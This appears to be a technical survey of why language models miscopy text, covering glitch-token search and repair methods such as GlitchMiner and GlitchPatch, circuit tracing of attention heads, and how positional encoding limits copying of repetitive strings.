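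The test is strict about prompts, but it checks only the next token. A model that starts to write the right string in smaller tokens still fails, because its first token isn't the one in the prompt. GlitchMiner may therefore flag some tokens that the model could reproduce as text.

### Why the search stays near the current token

A linear estimate ignores curvature, so for small changes its error grows roughly with the square of the distance. Halving the distance therefore cuts the error to about a quarter, while the predicted change falls only by half.

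Suppose a model chooses between the correct token and one wrong token, and the correct token's logit is higher by 4. The entropy is then 0.090. Suppose also that moving the embedding in some direction reduces this margin by 1 per unit of distance.

| Distance moved | Margin | Estimated entropy | True entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.125 | 0.132 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.373 | 0.693 |
| 8 | −4 | 0.655 | 0.090 |

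The first estimate is close, the second is about half the true value, and the third is about seven times too high. At a distance of 8, the model is as confident in the wrong answer as it was in the right one at the start.

The last row shows a confident error, which a search for high entropy tends to miss. Wu and colleagues found that glitch tokens had higher average entropy than normal tokens in all ten models they tested, but some glitch tokens could still produce confident errors.

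The experiments are consistent with the argument for searching only nearby tokens. When Wu and colleagues removed this restriction, the search found far fewer glitch tokens, and larger neighbourhoods generally gave worse results. The batch size mattered less, and the search still worked well when it selected one token at a time. For most models, starting from random tokens gave results close to those of the main experiments.

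However, staying close may help for another reason. Glitch tokens cluster, so the neighbours of one are likely to include others, and a search that tested them without using a gradient might also do well. A useful control would be to set both the neighbourhood and batch sizes to eight, so that every neighbour is tested and the gradient doesn't affect the selection. If this found as many glitch tokens as the standard setting, clustering would explain most of the benefit. *Mining Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models via Gradient-based Discrete Optimization* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024), the first version of the study, found that neighbourhoods that were too small also reduced accuracy on Llama-3.1-8B, which suggests that the control might not find as many.

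### Results on ten models

Wu and colleagues compared the methods by counting the glitch tokens among the first 1,000 and first 2,000 tokens each one selected.

| Model | Magikarp, first 1,000 | GlitchMiner, first 1,000 | Magikarp, first 2,000 | GlitchMiner, first 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 664 | 568 | 935 | 1,164 |
| Llama-2-7B | 100 | 319 | 186 | 532 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,893 | 1,839 |
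| Qwen2-7B | 999 | 1,000 | 1,842 | 1,847 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 678 | 744 | 984 | 1,019 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 623 | 775 | 983 | 1,089 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 393 | 396 | 496 | 516 |
| Phi-3-mini | 398 | 404 | 489 | 517 |
| Mistral-7B | 110 | 219 | 130 | 302 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 574 | 695 | 918 | 976 |
| Average | 553.9 | 612.0 | 885.6 | 980.1 |

GlitchMiner found about 10 percent more glitch tokens than Magikarp in both the first 1,000 and the first 2,000 tokens tested. Magikarp did better on Llama-3.1-8B in the first 1,000, by 664 to 568, and on Qwen2.5-7B in the first 2,000. The two Llama models and Mistral-7B account for about four-fifths of GlitchMiner's lead in the first 2,000. On the other seven models, Magikarp's ranking of tokens by their embeddings did almost as well as GlitchMiner's search, and the ranking doesn't require running the model before testing begins.

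GlitchHunter found only 40.9 glitch tokens in the first 1,000 and 83.0 in the first 2,000, compared with 99 percent precision in the original study. The two studies define glitch tokens differently, as Li and colleagues also counted failures on spelling and length tasks. GlitchHunter also has to test samples from every cluster before it can discard the unproductive ones, so it may perform poorly on a small fixed budget.

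The version of GlitchMiner published in March 2026 at AAAI, an AI conference, corrects one figure in the preprint by Wu and colleagues. It changes GlitchHunter's average for the first 2,000 from 93.0 to 83.0, which is the average of the individual results.

The first version, from October 2024, differs much more. It used a single prompt for testing, and Magikarp found four glitch tokens in the first 1,000 on Qwen2.5-7B, compared with all 1,000 in the later versions. The later versions require failure in more prompts, which can't raise the count, so the ranking or the test must have changed. GlitchMiner's average lead in the first 1,000 fell from 19 percentage points in the first version to about 6 now. The size of the lead evidently depends on how the baseline is set up and tested.

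These results are also weak evidence about searches for lookup errors. Local search suits single-token repetition because failures depend mainly on one token's vector and lie close together in the embedding space. In a lookup list, a combination of three ordinary nouns that causes an error may not be near any other combination that does.

### Splitting a glitch token into ordinary ones

The same text can usually be written in other tokens, so we can check whether a failure comes from the token or the text. In *GlitchPatch* (October 2026), Tang, Qi and colleagues used this to repair failures. They tested every vocabulary entry in ten models, including recent ones like Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4, and looked for a replacement for each glitch token. For example, one model mistook "fortawesome", which is a single token, for a fort-building game. When a space was added after "fort", the model correctly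 described an icon library. GlitchPatch aims for the same improvement without changing the text.

Deleting the tokenizer's rules for making glitch tokens repaired 37 and 41 percent of them in two models, but 10 and 6 percent of the normal tokens began to fail. Qwen3.8-27B, for instance, has trouble with `rastructure`, but its tokenizer also builds `Infrastructure` from that piece. Without the rule, the word "Infrastructure" became three tokens and failed the tests as well.

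GlitchPatch does not change the rules and replaces a glitch token only where it appears in the input. It builds a graph whose nodes are the byte boundaries in the token's text. Each normal token that covers the bytes between two boundaries is an edge, so a path from the first boundary to the last is a way to write the text in normal tokens. The method ranks these paths by how often the model fails on their tokens and on adjacent pairs of tokens. It tests up to eight paths in full prompts, picks the best, and confirms it with prompts not used to choose it.

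On average, this repaired 85.10 percent of the glitch tokens, ranging from 80.5 to 91.0 percent across the ten models. The final test used another new set of prompts, so the result isn't just luck from trying eight alternatives. The choice of split still matters a lot. On three of the models, undoing only the last merge repaired 38 to 44 percent, and splitting the text into single characters or bytes, with no limit on length, repaired 48 to 54 percent, while the searched splits repaired 85 to 89 percent.

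Tang and colleagues define glitch tokens by the same three tasks as Li and colleagues, so their overall rates don't measure miscopying alone. On average, 14.9 percent of a vocabulary counted as glitch tokens, and about a fifth of those failed only at counting characters. Of the 265,098 glitch tokens across the ten models, 146,079 failed the repetition task, and these made up 7 to 10 percent of each model's vocabulary. The repetition figures aren't comparable with GlitchMiner's because Tang and colleagues used one repetition prompt and included entries that GlitchMiner filters out, though they compared the output text and not just the next token.

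The repair rate for tokens that failed repetition, 82.24 percent, is the more relevant one for copying. Splitting a token may help with spelling and counting only because shorter pieces make the letters easier to identify, so improvement on those tasks is weak evidence about the original token's embedding.

Repair also helped models copy longer text. When Tang and colleagues asked five models to reproduce sentences of 15 to 25 tokens that each contained a glitch token, repair raised accuracy from 39.5 to 65.7 percent. It's hard to tell how many of the remaining errors come from the glitch tokens without knowing the models' accuracy on similar sentences that contain none.

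### What a successful split says about the cause

If a model miscopies a string when it is encoded as one token but copies it correctly when it is split into three, the fault lies largely in how the model represents the single token, because a general failure of the copying circuit would affect both versions.

Another kind of repair supports this conclusion. GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues tested for comparison, leaves the tokenization alone and mixes the glitch token's embedding with those of nearby normal tokens. It repaired 58 percent. GlitchCleaner, which adds small trained components inside the model, repaired 71 percent in the same comparison. Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, reported 87 percent in their own tests, so repair rates from different studies should be compared with caution. GlitchCleaner's success is also weaker evidence about the cause, because its added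 components could compensate for a fault elsewhere.

A model may fail to repeat a glitch token because a poor input embedding prevents it from recognizing the token, or because a poor output vector prevents it from writing a token it has recognized. Splitting the token's text into smaller, ordinary tokens avoids both problems, because the model can read those tokens and copy them one at a time, so this test doesn't show which vector caused the failure. To find out, a researcher could keep the glitch token in the prompt and check whether the model can write its text in smaller tokens. If it can, the input embedding contains enough information and the output vector is the likelier cause.

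A successful split makes a general defect in the attention heads unlikely, but it does not show that they worked normally on the original token. They may have attended to the wrong position because the embedding gave them a poor match, or attended to the right one and passed on too little information.

### Retokenization as a test for lookup errors

The same method can help explain a failing list. Suppose a search replaces `F` with " clock" and the model returns `9` instead of `3`. The researcher can replace the single token " clock" with two tokens, " cl" and "ock", without changing the text. If the model now answers `3`, the error depended on the vector for " clock".

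That vector might be well trained but similar to the embedding of `C`, in which case splitting the token would remove the similarity along with the error. The repetition test can help distinguish this from poor training. If the model repeats " clock" without difficulty, similarity between keys is the more likely cause.

The test also needs a control, because a split changes the length of the list and produces a sequence that the tokenizer would never output. Splitting a harmless distractor in the same list shows whether these side effects alone can remove the error. If the error persists after " clock" is split, the result is ambiguous, since the fixed splits in the GlitchPatch study failed to repair about half or more of the glitch tokens. Trying several splits gives a more reliable answer.

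Glitch tokens are easier to exclude before the search. Testing 5,000 nouns with three prompts takes 15,000 short runs, about as much compute as 58 steps of GCG. Few common nouns are likely to fail, but a search will tend to find the ones that do.

### Failures that splitting does not explain

Tang and colleagues break down the tokens that GlitchPatch did not repair in Qwen3.8-27B. The model had 29,451 glitch tokens under the three-task definition, and 3,681 of them remained after GlitchPatch.

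| Reason | Share of all glitch tokens |
|---|---|
| No other way to write the text in normal tokens within the length limit | 5.0% |
| Best split improved the results too little | about 5.6% |
| Split chosen, but failed the final test | about 1.7% |
| Original failed all 12 selection prompts, so no comparison was possible | about 0.1% |
| Split rejected in the confirmation test | about 0.1% |

The first group consists of single bytes and other short units. They have no alternative split to test, so splitting can't show whether their failures come from the token or the text. The second group is partly the result of a cautious threshold. Accepting any improvement raised the repair rate from 87.5 to 90.2 percent but made the replacements less reliable. For the rest, the model may have trouble with the text in any form, or there may be a better split outside the eight the method tried.

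Lack of training also can't explain every glitch token. Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens made up more than 2 percent of all tokens in three widely used chat datasets. Tokens that common are unlikely to be missing from a model's training text. Many of them may be familiar tokens that the model can repeat but whose spelling or length it gets wrong.

The 7- and 13-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 have the same tokenizer and learned from the same data, but Li and colleagues found an overlap of only 34 percent between their glitch tokens. A token's frequency in the training data therefore can't fully determine whether a model fails on it. Differences in size, randomness in training and borderline test results could all contribute, and neither embeddings nor splits show how much each one matters.

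## Tracing searched errors to the attention heads that copy

Models also make errors on tokens that they can repeat correctly. To explain those errors, a researcher has to find the part of the model that produces the wrong answer. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo's acronym search is a useful example because it starts with failing inputs found by an optimizer and traces the errors to a single attention head. It is an early result on a small model, GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each.

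To complete "The Chief Executive Officer (CE" with "O", the model attends from the last position to the third word and copies its initial.

### Locating the heads with activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal vector in one run of the model with the corresponding vector from another run. The two prompts should differ in only one respect. García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024), in *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, mapped the acronym circuit with pairs such as these:

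`The Cane Knee Lender (CK`

`The Cane Knee Tandem (CK`

The correct next letter is "L" for the first prompt and "T" for the second. The researchers ran the model on the first prompt but substituted one vector from the second. If the margin of "L" over the other capital letters fell sharply, that vector contained information about the third word.

They started with the whole vector at each position and layer. In the early layers, the information was at the third word. From layer 8 onwards, it began to appear at the last position, so some heads in those layers had to be moving it. Patching the heads one at a time singled out four, which the researchers call letter mover heads: 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4. (Head 8.11 is head 11 in layer 8, with both numbers counted from zero.)

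To check that these heads were enough, they replaced every head's output with its average over the dataset, then restored the heads one by one. Restoring head 8.11 alone raised the margin for the third letter from about −1 to about 2. With eight heads restored, the model did as well as with all 144.

These experiments show which heads the model needs by breaking a correct answer. To explain an error, a researcher can do the reverse and copy vectors from a successful run into a failing one, as Arora and colleagues did when they restored single vectors in runs on their corrupted key-value lists.

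### Measuring each head's contribution with logit attribution

Every head adds its output to the vector at the current position, and the model computes the logits from the final sum. The difference between the logits of a wrong token $w$ and the correct token $y$ is therefore a sum of separate contributions:

$$z_w-z_y=\sum_c (u_w-u_y)\cdot o_c.$$

Here $o_c$ is the output of component $c$ at the last position, and $u_w$ is the output vector of token $w$. The model also rescales the sum before computing the logits, so researchers usually hold the scale fixed at its value in that run.

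Suppose the correct letter is A but the model answers Q. Head 8.11 might contribute −1.2 to Q's lead over A, head 9.9 −0.6, head 10.10 +2.5, and everything else −0.4, for a total lead of +0.3. Without head 10.10, A would lead by 2.2, provided that nothing else changed.

Logit attribution needs one forward pass for all the heads, while patching needs one for each head. But attribution measures only what a head adds directly to the logits. A head in layer 8 can also affect them by changing the input to head 10.10, and patching includes that indirect effect because it reruns the later layers.

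### What the acronym search found

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo used patching on the third letter to locate heads 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10. They then optimized the third word over one-token nouns by embedding projection, until they had 1,000 samples that the model got wrong. Among these samples, words beginning with A were over-represented by a factor of about six, and words beginning with S by a factor of about three. Logit attribution on the failures showed that head 10.10 pushed the answer towards Q.

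The weights of the letter mover heads make this kind of error plausible. García-Carrasco and colleagues calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given capital letter. A head that copied perfectly would always raise the logit of that same letter. Head 8.11 did so only faintly, and the pattern became clear only when they summed the outputs of all four heads. The heads evidently copy letters as a group, so a wrong contribution from one head usually does no harm, but it causes an error when the others are too weak to outweigh it.

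The push towards Q might be useful for words that begin with Q. The circuit study couldn't have shown this in its main dataset, which excluded acronyms containing Q, U or X because few common nouns start with those letters.

### Testing the diagnosis

Nouns beginning with A may be over-represented among the failures partly because the optimizer reaches them more often. If A nouns and B nouns both fail 2 percent of the time, but the search reaches A nouns six times as often, the failures will contain six times as many A nouns as B nouns, even though the model handles both equally well. Embedding projection could easily cause this bias, since it always moves to the nearest allowed noun, and some nouns are nearest to more of the points the search visits. The 1,000 samples may also repeat a few nouns many times.

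As a control, one can try every noun in the list, which takes little compute because only one word changes. The circuit study began with a public list of 6,775 nouns, only some of which are single tokens, so testing them with 100 different pairs of opening words would take at most 677,500 short runs. This gives a failure rate for each initial without using an optimizer. If 12 percent of A nouns fail and only 2 percent of all nouns do, the model really is weaker on A nouns.

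An outdated target letter could also distort the count. If the program still expected "O" after the search had moved from "Officer" to "Apple", nouns starting with A could be overrepresented among the recorded failures for that reason alone. The push towards Q is some evidence against this, because an outdated label would make the word's own initial look like the wrong answer. A full check would confirm that, in every recorded failure, the model's top-ranked capital letter differs from the initial of the final word.

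Logit attribution shows which head writes the wrong letter, but not why. Head 10.10 could be attending to the wrong word, or it could be attending to the right word but turning that word's vector into the wrong letter. Earlier layers could also have given the word a vector that doesn't clearly represent its initial. This last possibility is worth checking because the two studies used different kinds of words. In the circuit study, each word was two tokens, and the first was just a space and the capital letter, which the head could copy. In the search, the third word was a single token such as " Officer", so the model had to have learned how the token is spelled.

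Splitting the failing noun so that its initial is a separate token would test for a spelling problem. Another test is to replace only what the head reads. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) does this for heads that appear to copy names. It changes only the value vector at the name's position and checks whether the head's effect follows the new name. For the acronym, the replacement could come from a noun starting with A that the model gets right. If head 10.10 attends to the third word in both cases and the push towards Q disappears, the fault lies in the vector that reaches the head.

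### Predicting errors from a known circuit

A researcher who understands a circuit can sometimes work out what will break it without using an optimizer. The best-known example uses sentences that mention Mary and John and then end with "John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) traced GPT-2 Small's answer to 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. The S-inhibition heads pass this information to the last position, where it makes the name mover heads attend less to "John". The name movers then attend to the remaining name and copy it.

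This suggests that repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a middle sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice before the model had to predict one of them. The model gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4 percent of these passages, compared with 0.7 percent of ordinary sentences. When the middle sentence repeated "John" instead of "Mary", the rate was 0.4 percent, so the extra sentence alone doesn't explain the errors.

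They were cautious about this result because the passages are simple enough that someone could have found them without knowing the circuit. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", a behavior their analysis didn't cover, so they didn't fully understand why the model failed.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) studied that question in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They compared the full model with the circuit alone, which they isolated by replacing everything outside it with average values. The table gives the correct name's logit minus the wrong name's.

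| Sentences | Full model | Circuit in isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| Correct name occurs twice | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| Correct name occurs three times | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The change that makes the full model less reliable barely affects the isolated circuit. In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention between the second "Mary" and the second "John". The isolated circuit omits the path from the second "Mary" to the heads that detect repetition, because that path made little difference on ordinary sentences. Head 8.6 then attends mainly to "John", which leads to the right answer. When Nainani and colleagues mapped new circuits on the altered sentences, they found the same heads with extra connections from the added words. A circuit mapped only on correct answers can therefore omit the connection that causes the errors.

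Toy transformers with 5,000 to 10,000 parameters provide an even simpler case. Their task was to continue strings in which one random block of six letters occurs four times, such as `ABCDEFABCDEF…`. In these models, the direct path from a letter's embedding to the logits can be written as a matrix that gives each letter's effect on every letter's logit. One summary of such a matrix uses its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

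$$\frac{\sum_i\lambda_i}{\sum_i|\lambda_i|}.$$

A value near 1 means letters tend to promote themselves, and a value near −1 means they tend to suppress themselves. The value here was close to −1. Suppression helps on most strings, because the letter just seen is rarely the next one, but it should hurt on blocks such as `AABBCC`. On these, the average loss did rise, from 1.24 to 2.31 in a one-layer model modified to allow induction and from 1.40 to 2.31 in a two-layer model. Average loss doesn't show how often the top-ranked letter was wrong.

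Strings like these belong to the training distribution, but only one random block in 17,576 has three doubled letters in a row, so a random test of 1,000 strings would have about a 6 percent chance of including one. Reading the weights found them immediately, but it finds only errors that someone thinks to derive from the circuit. The push towards Q would have been hard to guess from a general description of letter mover heads.

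### Tracing lookup errors in larger models

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have traced optimizer-found lookup errors to individual heads in a model much larger than GPT-2 Small. Several have traced errors on prompts that researchers wrote or generated by rule, and the same methods would work on errors found by an optimizer.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) had earlier studied a larger model, GPT-2 Medium, in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. They gave it descriptions of three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. The model always named one of the three colours, but was right only 49.6 percent of the time. It used largely the same heads as for the sentences with two names, but its inhibition heads spread their signal over all the colours and so did not help it choose the right one. When the researchers adjusted four heads to behave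 as they do in the name task, accuracy rose to 93.7 percent.

The most complete recent example is from Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*. Their prompts assign several values to a variable in succession and ask for the current one, and the typical error is to return an old value. For 120 failures in Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, they made a successful twin by renaming the variable in the earlier assignments. The values and their positions stayed the same. They then patched parts of the successful run into the failing one and measured the recovery:

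$$R=100\cdot\frac{g_{\text{patched}}-g_{\text{failed}}}{g_{\text{successful}}-g_{\text{failed}}},$$

where $g$ is the score of the correct value minus that of the old one. If $g$ is −1 in the failing run, 4 in the successful run and 2 after patching, the recovery is 60 percent.

Replacing vectors in the late layers recovered 78 percent on average, and replacing them in the early and middle layers recovered almost nothing. This is limited evidence about the cause of the error, since a vector near the end of the model largely determines the output whatever the cause. Replacing attention keys was more informative. Replacing the keys of the old assignments recovered 49 percent, while replacing the key of the current assignment made the error worse. Evidently, the old assignments matched the question too well.

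To identify individual heads, Guo and colleagues used Pythia-160M, which is small enough to test exhaustively. They measured separately where a head attends and what it would write from each position. When the model answered correctly, head 2 of layer 8 gave the current value an attention score 1.86 higher than the strongest old value's. When the model returned an old value, the current value's score was 6.31 lower than the strongest old value's. What the head would write from the current value hardly changed. In these errors, the head therefore attends to the wrong place but copies normally. Logit attribution in the acronym study did not distinguish errors in attention from errors in copying.

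They also chose the heads on one set of examples and tested them on another. Removing the heads that favoured old values corrected 38.4 percent of the new errors, compared with an average of 8.7 percent for random sets of heads from the same layers. Some random sets corrected nearly 30 percent, so a single random set would have been a poor control. An earlier estimate that used the same examples for choosing and testing was 6.4 points higher.

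The heads that copy well on easy prompts may not be the ones that matter for errors. In Qwen2.5-7B, only two of the eight heads that best followed the latest assignment were among the top sixteen for copying a value assigned only once.

Redirecting attention also changed answers in larger models. In Llama-3.1-8B, raising the selected heads' attention scores at the current value and lowering them at the old ones corrected 395 of 467 old-value errors without making any correct answer wrong. In Qwen2.5-14B, a simpler version with a fixed adjustment corrected only 13 of 491. Both versions depended on knowing in advance which value was current, so they test the explanation but aren't a general fix.

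Sometimes the right answer is hard to find anywhere in the model. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal vectors, on lookup lists with eight pairs. When the 14 models tested made errors, the probes identified the correct value about 32 percent of the time on average, compared with 12.5 percent for guessing among the values in the list. The information was still present in at least some failures. In the others, the model may have lost it or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

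In a separate test on eight models, Ravulapalli and colleagues shifted the internal vector towards the probe's answer whenever that answer differed from the model's. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 3 to 36 percent of previously correct answers became wrong, depending on the model.

The cause of a copying failure may also lie outside the heads that copy. LLaMA-2 sometimes fails to keep repeating a word when told to. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025) traces this to neurons that normally mark the first token of a text. A long run of identical tokens activates them too, because the first attention layer doesn't distinguish such a run from a single token.

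### From failing lists to a diagnosis

Suppose a search on the running example has returned 200 failing lists. In 80 of them, " clock" has replaced `F` and the model answers `9` instead of `3`.

1. **Group the failures.** Sort them by the wrong answer and by the changed keys that the error depends on. Keep outputs that aren't values from the list separate, since they probably have a different cause. Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, made this division in a task with two competing keys, and found that 65 to 100 percent of the errors were wrong values, depending on the model and the distance to the question.

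2. **Pair each failure with a near-identical success.** Replace " clock" with another one-token noun with which the model answers `3`. The length, the values and their positions then stay the same. Use several different nouns across the pairs, so that the comparison doesn't depend on a peculiarity of one of them. Set half of the pairs aside.

3. **Locate the component.** Use logit attribution to list the heads that favour `9` over `3`, then patch each of them, and the heads in earlier layers, from the successful run into the failing one. For the heads with the highest recovery, patch the attention weights and the value vectors separately. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses two controls that fit here: patching an equal number of random heads, and patching from a prompt with the same structure but different tokens. If either works as well as the real patch,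 the result doesn't support the proposed explanation.

4. **Intervene.** If the head attends too strongly to `9`, lower its attention score there and check whether the model returns `3`. Then raise the score in successful lists and see whether `9` appears. A head may matter even if removing it changes little, because others can take over its work. When Wang and colleagues disabled all the name mover heads, backup heads replaced them, and the circuit's preference for the correct name fell by only 5 percent. The change should also leave other answers alone. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), which traces wrong answers that follow a misleading cue, measures this as the share of uncued prompts that keep their correct answer.

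5. **Confirm the diagnosis on fresh cases.** Repeat the intervention on the pairs set aside, then use the diagnosis to predict new errors. If " clock" causes the error because the head confuses it with `C`, other nouns that the head matches as strongly should cause it too. Measure the head's attention score for all 5,000 nouns and test the 50 highest, leaving out any that the search has already tried. If they fail no more often than 50 random nouns, the explanation applies to " clock" at most.

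## Repeated text and competing matches as known causes of error

A long, repetitive string is enough to make leading models miscopy, and an extra item that competes with the right one can make them look up the wrong value. Anyone can write such inputs without an optimizer. They are good starting points for a search and a baseline for judging it, since there is little reason to run a model 257,000 times to find an error that a ten-line program could have produced.

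### Binary strings and number lists

In June 2026, Wen and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus on strings of two symbols. They built some of the strings with a recursive rule that starts from one random digit. Each round writes the string so far, then a new random digit, then the string so far again:

`0` → `010` → `0101010` → `010101000101010`

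The last string begins and ends with `0101010`. The digit `0` follows the first occurrence, and the string ends after the second. A model that finds its place by matching context has to look back past all seven digits to tell the two occurrences apart, and past 511 digits in a string of 1,023.

In the other strings, each symbol was `a` with 95 percent probability and `b` otherwise, which gives long runs of `a` with rare interruptions. The researchers drew 50 strings of each kind from each of five length ranges, the shortest 128 to 255 symbols and the longest 2,048 to 4,095. All the strings fit easily into the models' contexts, but every model failed on a substantial share of them, and accuracy fell with length, often to well below 50 percent.

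The number lists look more like everyday work. Each contains 200 to 500 readings from a simulated signal, such as a triangle wave or a pulse train, and the model has to rewrite them as a Python list. The signal repeats a cycle of at most ten values, rounded to two decimals. Accuracy again fell with length.

These lists probably test something different from what the binary strings test. In an exactly periodic list, it hardly matters if the model loses its place by a whole cycle, because the next value is the same. But the model can't determine when to stop by matching. Wen and colleagues report only whether the whole list was right, so their scores don't show how many failures were lists of the wrong length.

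### The repeat-then-flip experiment

To vary repetition without varying length, Wen and colleagues repeated a random block of 4, 6, 8 or 10 symbols until the string had 1,000 symbols. They then changed each symbol independently with a fixed probability. A block of ten stays intact 82 percent of the time if that probability is 2 percent, and 35 percent of the time if it is 10 percent. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-plus all copied less accurately as more blocks stayed intact, for all four block lengths.

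This is good evidence that repetition causes errors, since every string had the same length, but two different mistakes could produce the result. The model might jump to the wrong occurrence of a block and continue copying from there. It might also copy from the right position but "correct" a changed symbol back to the pattern, which hundreds of intact blocks have made predictable. Aligning the outputs with the sources would distinguish the two, because a correction leaves the later symbols aligned, while a jump usually shifts them or makes the copy reproduce the changes that follow the wrong block.

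Jelassi and colleagues ran a similar experiment earlier. They planted duplicates in strings and found that their small transformer began to fail when a run of five or more letters occurred twice. Its accuracy was similar to that of a program that copies purely by matching five letters. The leading models of 2026 are presumably more complicated, but they also have trouble with this kind of string.

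Shuffling the words of a passage can make it harder to copy, even though this adds no repeated words. Jelassi and colleagues also had pretrained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters copy passages of web text, first in their original order and then shuffled, and accuracy was lower on the shuffled versions. Ordinary word order evidently helps a model copy, so a search over jumbled text starts without that help.

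### How much repetition a string contains

Accuracy fell with length in the binary tests, but longer strings also contain longer repeats. The choice of symbols affects repeat length even more. Here are rough estimates of the longest passage that occurs at least twice.

| String | Longest repeated passage |
|---|---|
| 3,000 random letters | about 5 letters |
| 1,000 random binary digits | about 19 digits |
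| 1,000 symbols, 95 percent of them `a` | roughly 100 symbols |
| 1,023 digits from the recursive rule | at least 511 digits |

In *Copying Under Repetition*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to copy strings of 30 to 3,000 lowercase letters, with 50 trials for each length and condition. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly even in long strings, as expected if repetition causes the errors. Their accuracy dropped on long strings made of a single letter or of single-letter blocks averaging about 100 letters.

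When asked to copy 300 `b`s, Qwen3.5 returned 79,984. It probably stopped only because it reached its output limit of 20,000 tokens, since a common tokenizer packs four `b`s into one token. In other trials it stopped too early or gave an empty answer. Of the 112 empty answers, 69 were on single-letter strings, 43 on strings of blocks, and none on random letters. Guo, Yang and colleagues count these as copying failures, which is reasonable for a user's purposes. But an empty answer may have a different cause from an overrun, so a researcher looking for causes should count the two separately.

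### Why one layer cannot keep its place

Both groups trace the errors to the way transformers represent position. In the simplest case, Wen and colleagues prove that no single layer with purely relative positions can copy every binary string of up to five digits. Their proof uses four partly finished copies. In the table, a slash separates the source from the copy, and the last two columns give positions counted back from the last digit written.

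| Source and copy so far | Correct next digit | Digit three places back | Digit five places back |
|---|---|---|---|
| `00010/0` | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| `01000/0` | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| `100/10` | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `001/00` | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the first two rows the answer is five places back, and in the last two it is three places back. The last digit written is always `0`, so the layer forms the same query each time, and the attention score it gives to a digit depends only on that digit and its distance. To get the first two rows right, it has to rely more on the digit five places back. To get the last two right, it has to rely more on the one three places back. (The full proof also has to deal with the digits already in the copy, which differ between the last two rows.)

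A second layer removes the obstacle, because the first can compute each token's distance from the separator. But training doesn't reliably produce this solution. Wen and colleagues trained small models on random binary strings of up to 100 digits. The models copied new random strings perfectly but did poorly on strings in which one symbol was much more common than the other. Models trained on unbalanced strings learned to copy every kind of string in the study, but only up to about the training length.

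The attention maps of a two-layer model fit this pattern. In a failed copy of 100 digits, the last layer attended to the correct source positions, but at regular intervals it also gave large weights to wrong positions nearby. The attention to the separators broke up once the copy had passed the training length. The maps show only a few failed copies, and the researchers didn't change the attention to see whether the errors would go away. The maps therefore illustrate the explanation more than they test it.

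A better test is to change how the model represents position and train it again. In a scheme called 2D-RoPE, each token gets a row and a column, and a line break starts a new row. If source and copy stand on separate lines, a token and its copy are always the same number of columns apart, however long the string is. Wen and colleagues pretrained 1.4-billion-parameter models with this scheme and with RoPE, the standard one, which rotates query and key vectors so that their match depends on distance. They then trained both to copy unbalanced strings of up to about 1,000 tokens. At that length, both models were nearly perfect. At 2,000 tokens the standard model copied 27 percent of strings exactly and the 2D model all of them, and at 4,000 the figures were 0 and 92 percent. (The study also gives results for the recursive strings, but its two tables disagree about which model they belong to.)

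Fine-tuning alone was less help. Qwen3-8B still failed after the same training on unbalanced strings.

### When to stop copying a single letter

When copying a string of identical letters, a model doesn't need to track which token to copy next, because every source token is the same. It only has to stop at the right length. Guo, Yang and colleagues prove that certain transformers can't do this for long strings because of rounding.

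Softmax divides by a sum over all positions, and a computer stores that sum with limited precision. Suppose it keeps eight significant binary digits and every repeated letter adds 1. The sum grows normally up to 256, but above that the storable numbers are two apart, so 256 + 1 rounds back to 256 and the sum stops growing. Another letter now changes nothing in this layer, and after a somewhat longer run it changes nothing in the layers above either. The logits after 1,000 and 1,001 letters are then identical, so a model that correctly writes the last letter will keep writing it until it runs out of context.

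The resulting behavior looks just like Qwen3.5's overrun, but the proof probably doesn't explain it. The proof assumes that the computer adds terms from left to right and rounds the sum after each addition. Software commonly keeps such sums with 24 significant bits, so they stop growing only after about 17 million equal terms. The proof also covers only models without positional information, or with a distance penalty that eventually becomes constant, which excludes RoPE.

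Training experiments show that other models have the same problem. Guo, Yang and colleagues trained six-layer transformers on strings of up to 2,000 letters, including many with long blocks. One string in ten consisted of a single letter. The table gives the share of strings near the maximum training length that the models copied exactly, averaged over three training runs.

| Positional scheme | Random letters | Blocks of letters | A single letter |
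|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% |
| RoPE | 97.2% | 80.9% | 25.7% |
| ALiBi (penalty grows with distance) | 99.7% | 92.7% | 12.2% |
| Hard-ALiBi (some heads see only the last few tokens) | 100.0% | 21.5% | 5.6% |
| Sinusoidal (position added to the embedding) | 96.9% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Value rotation, two layers | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

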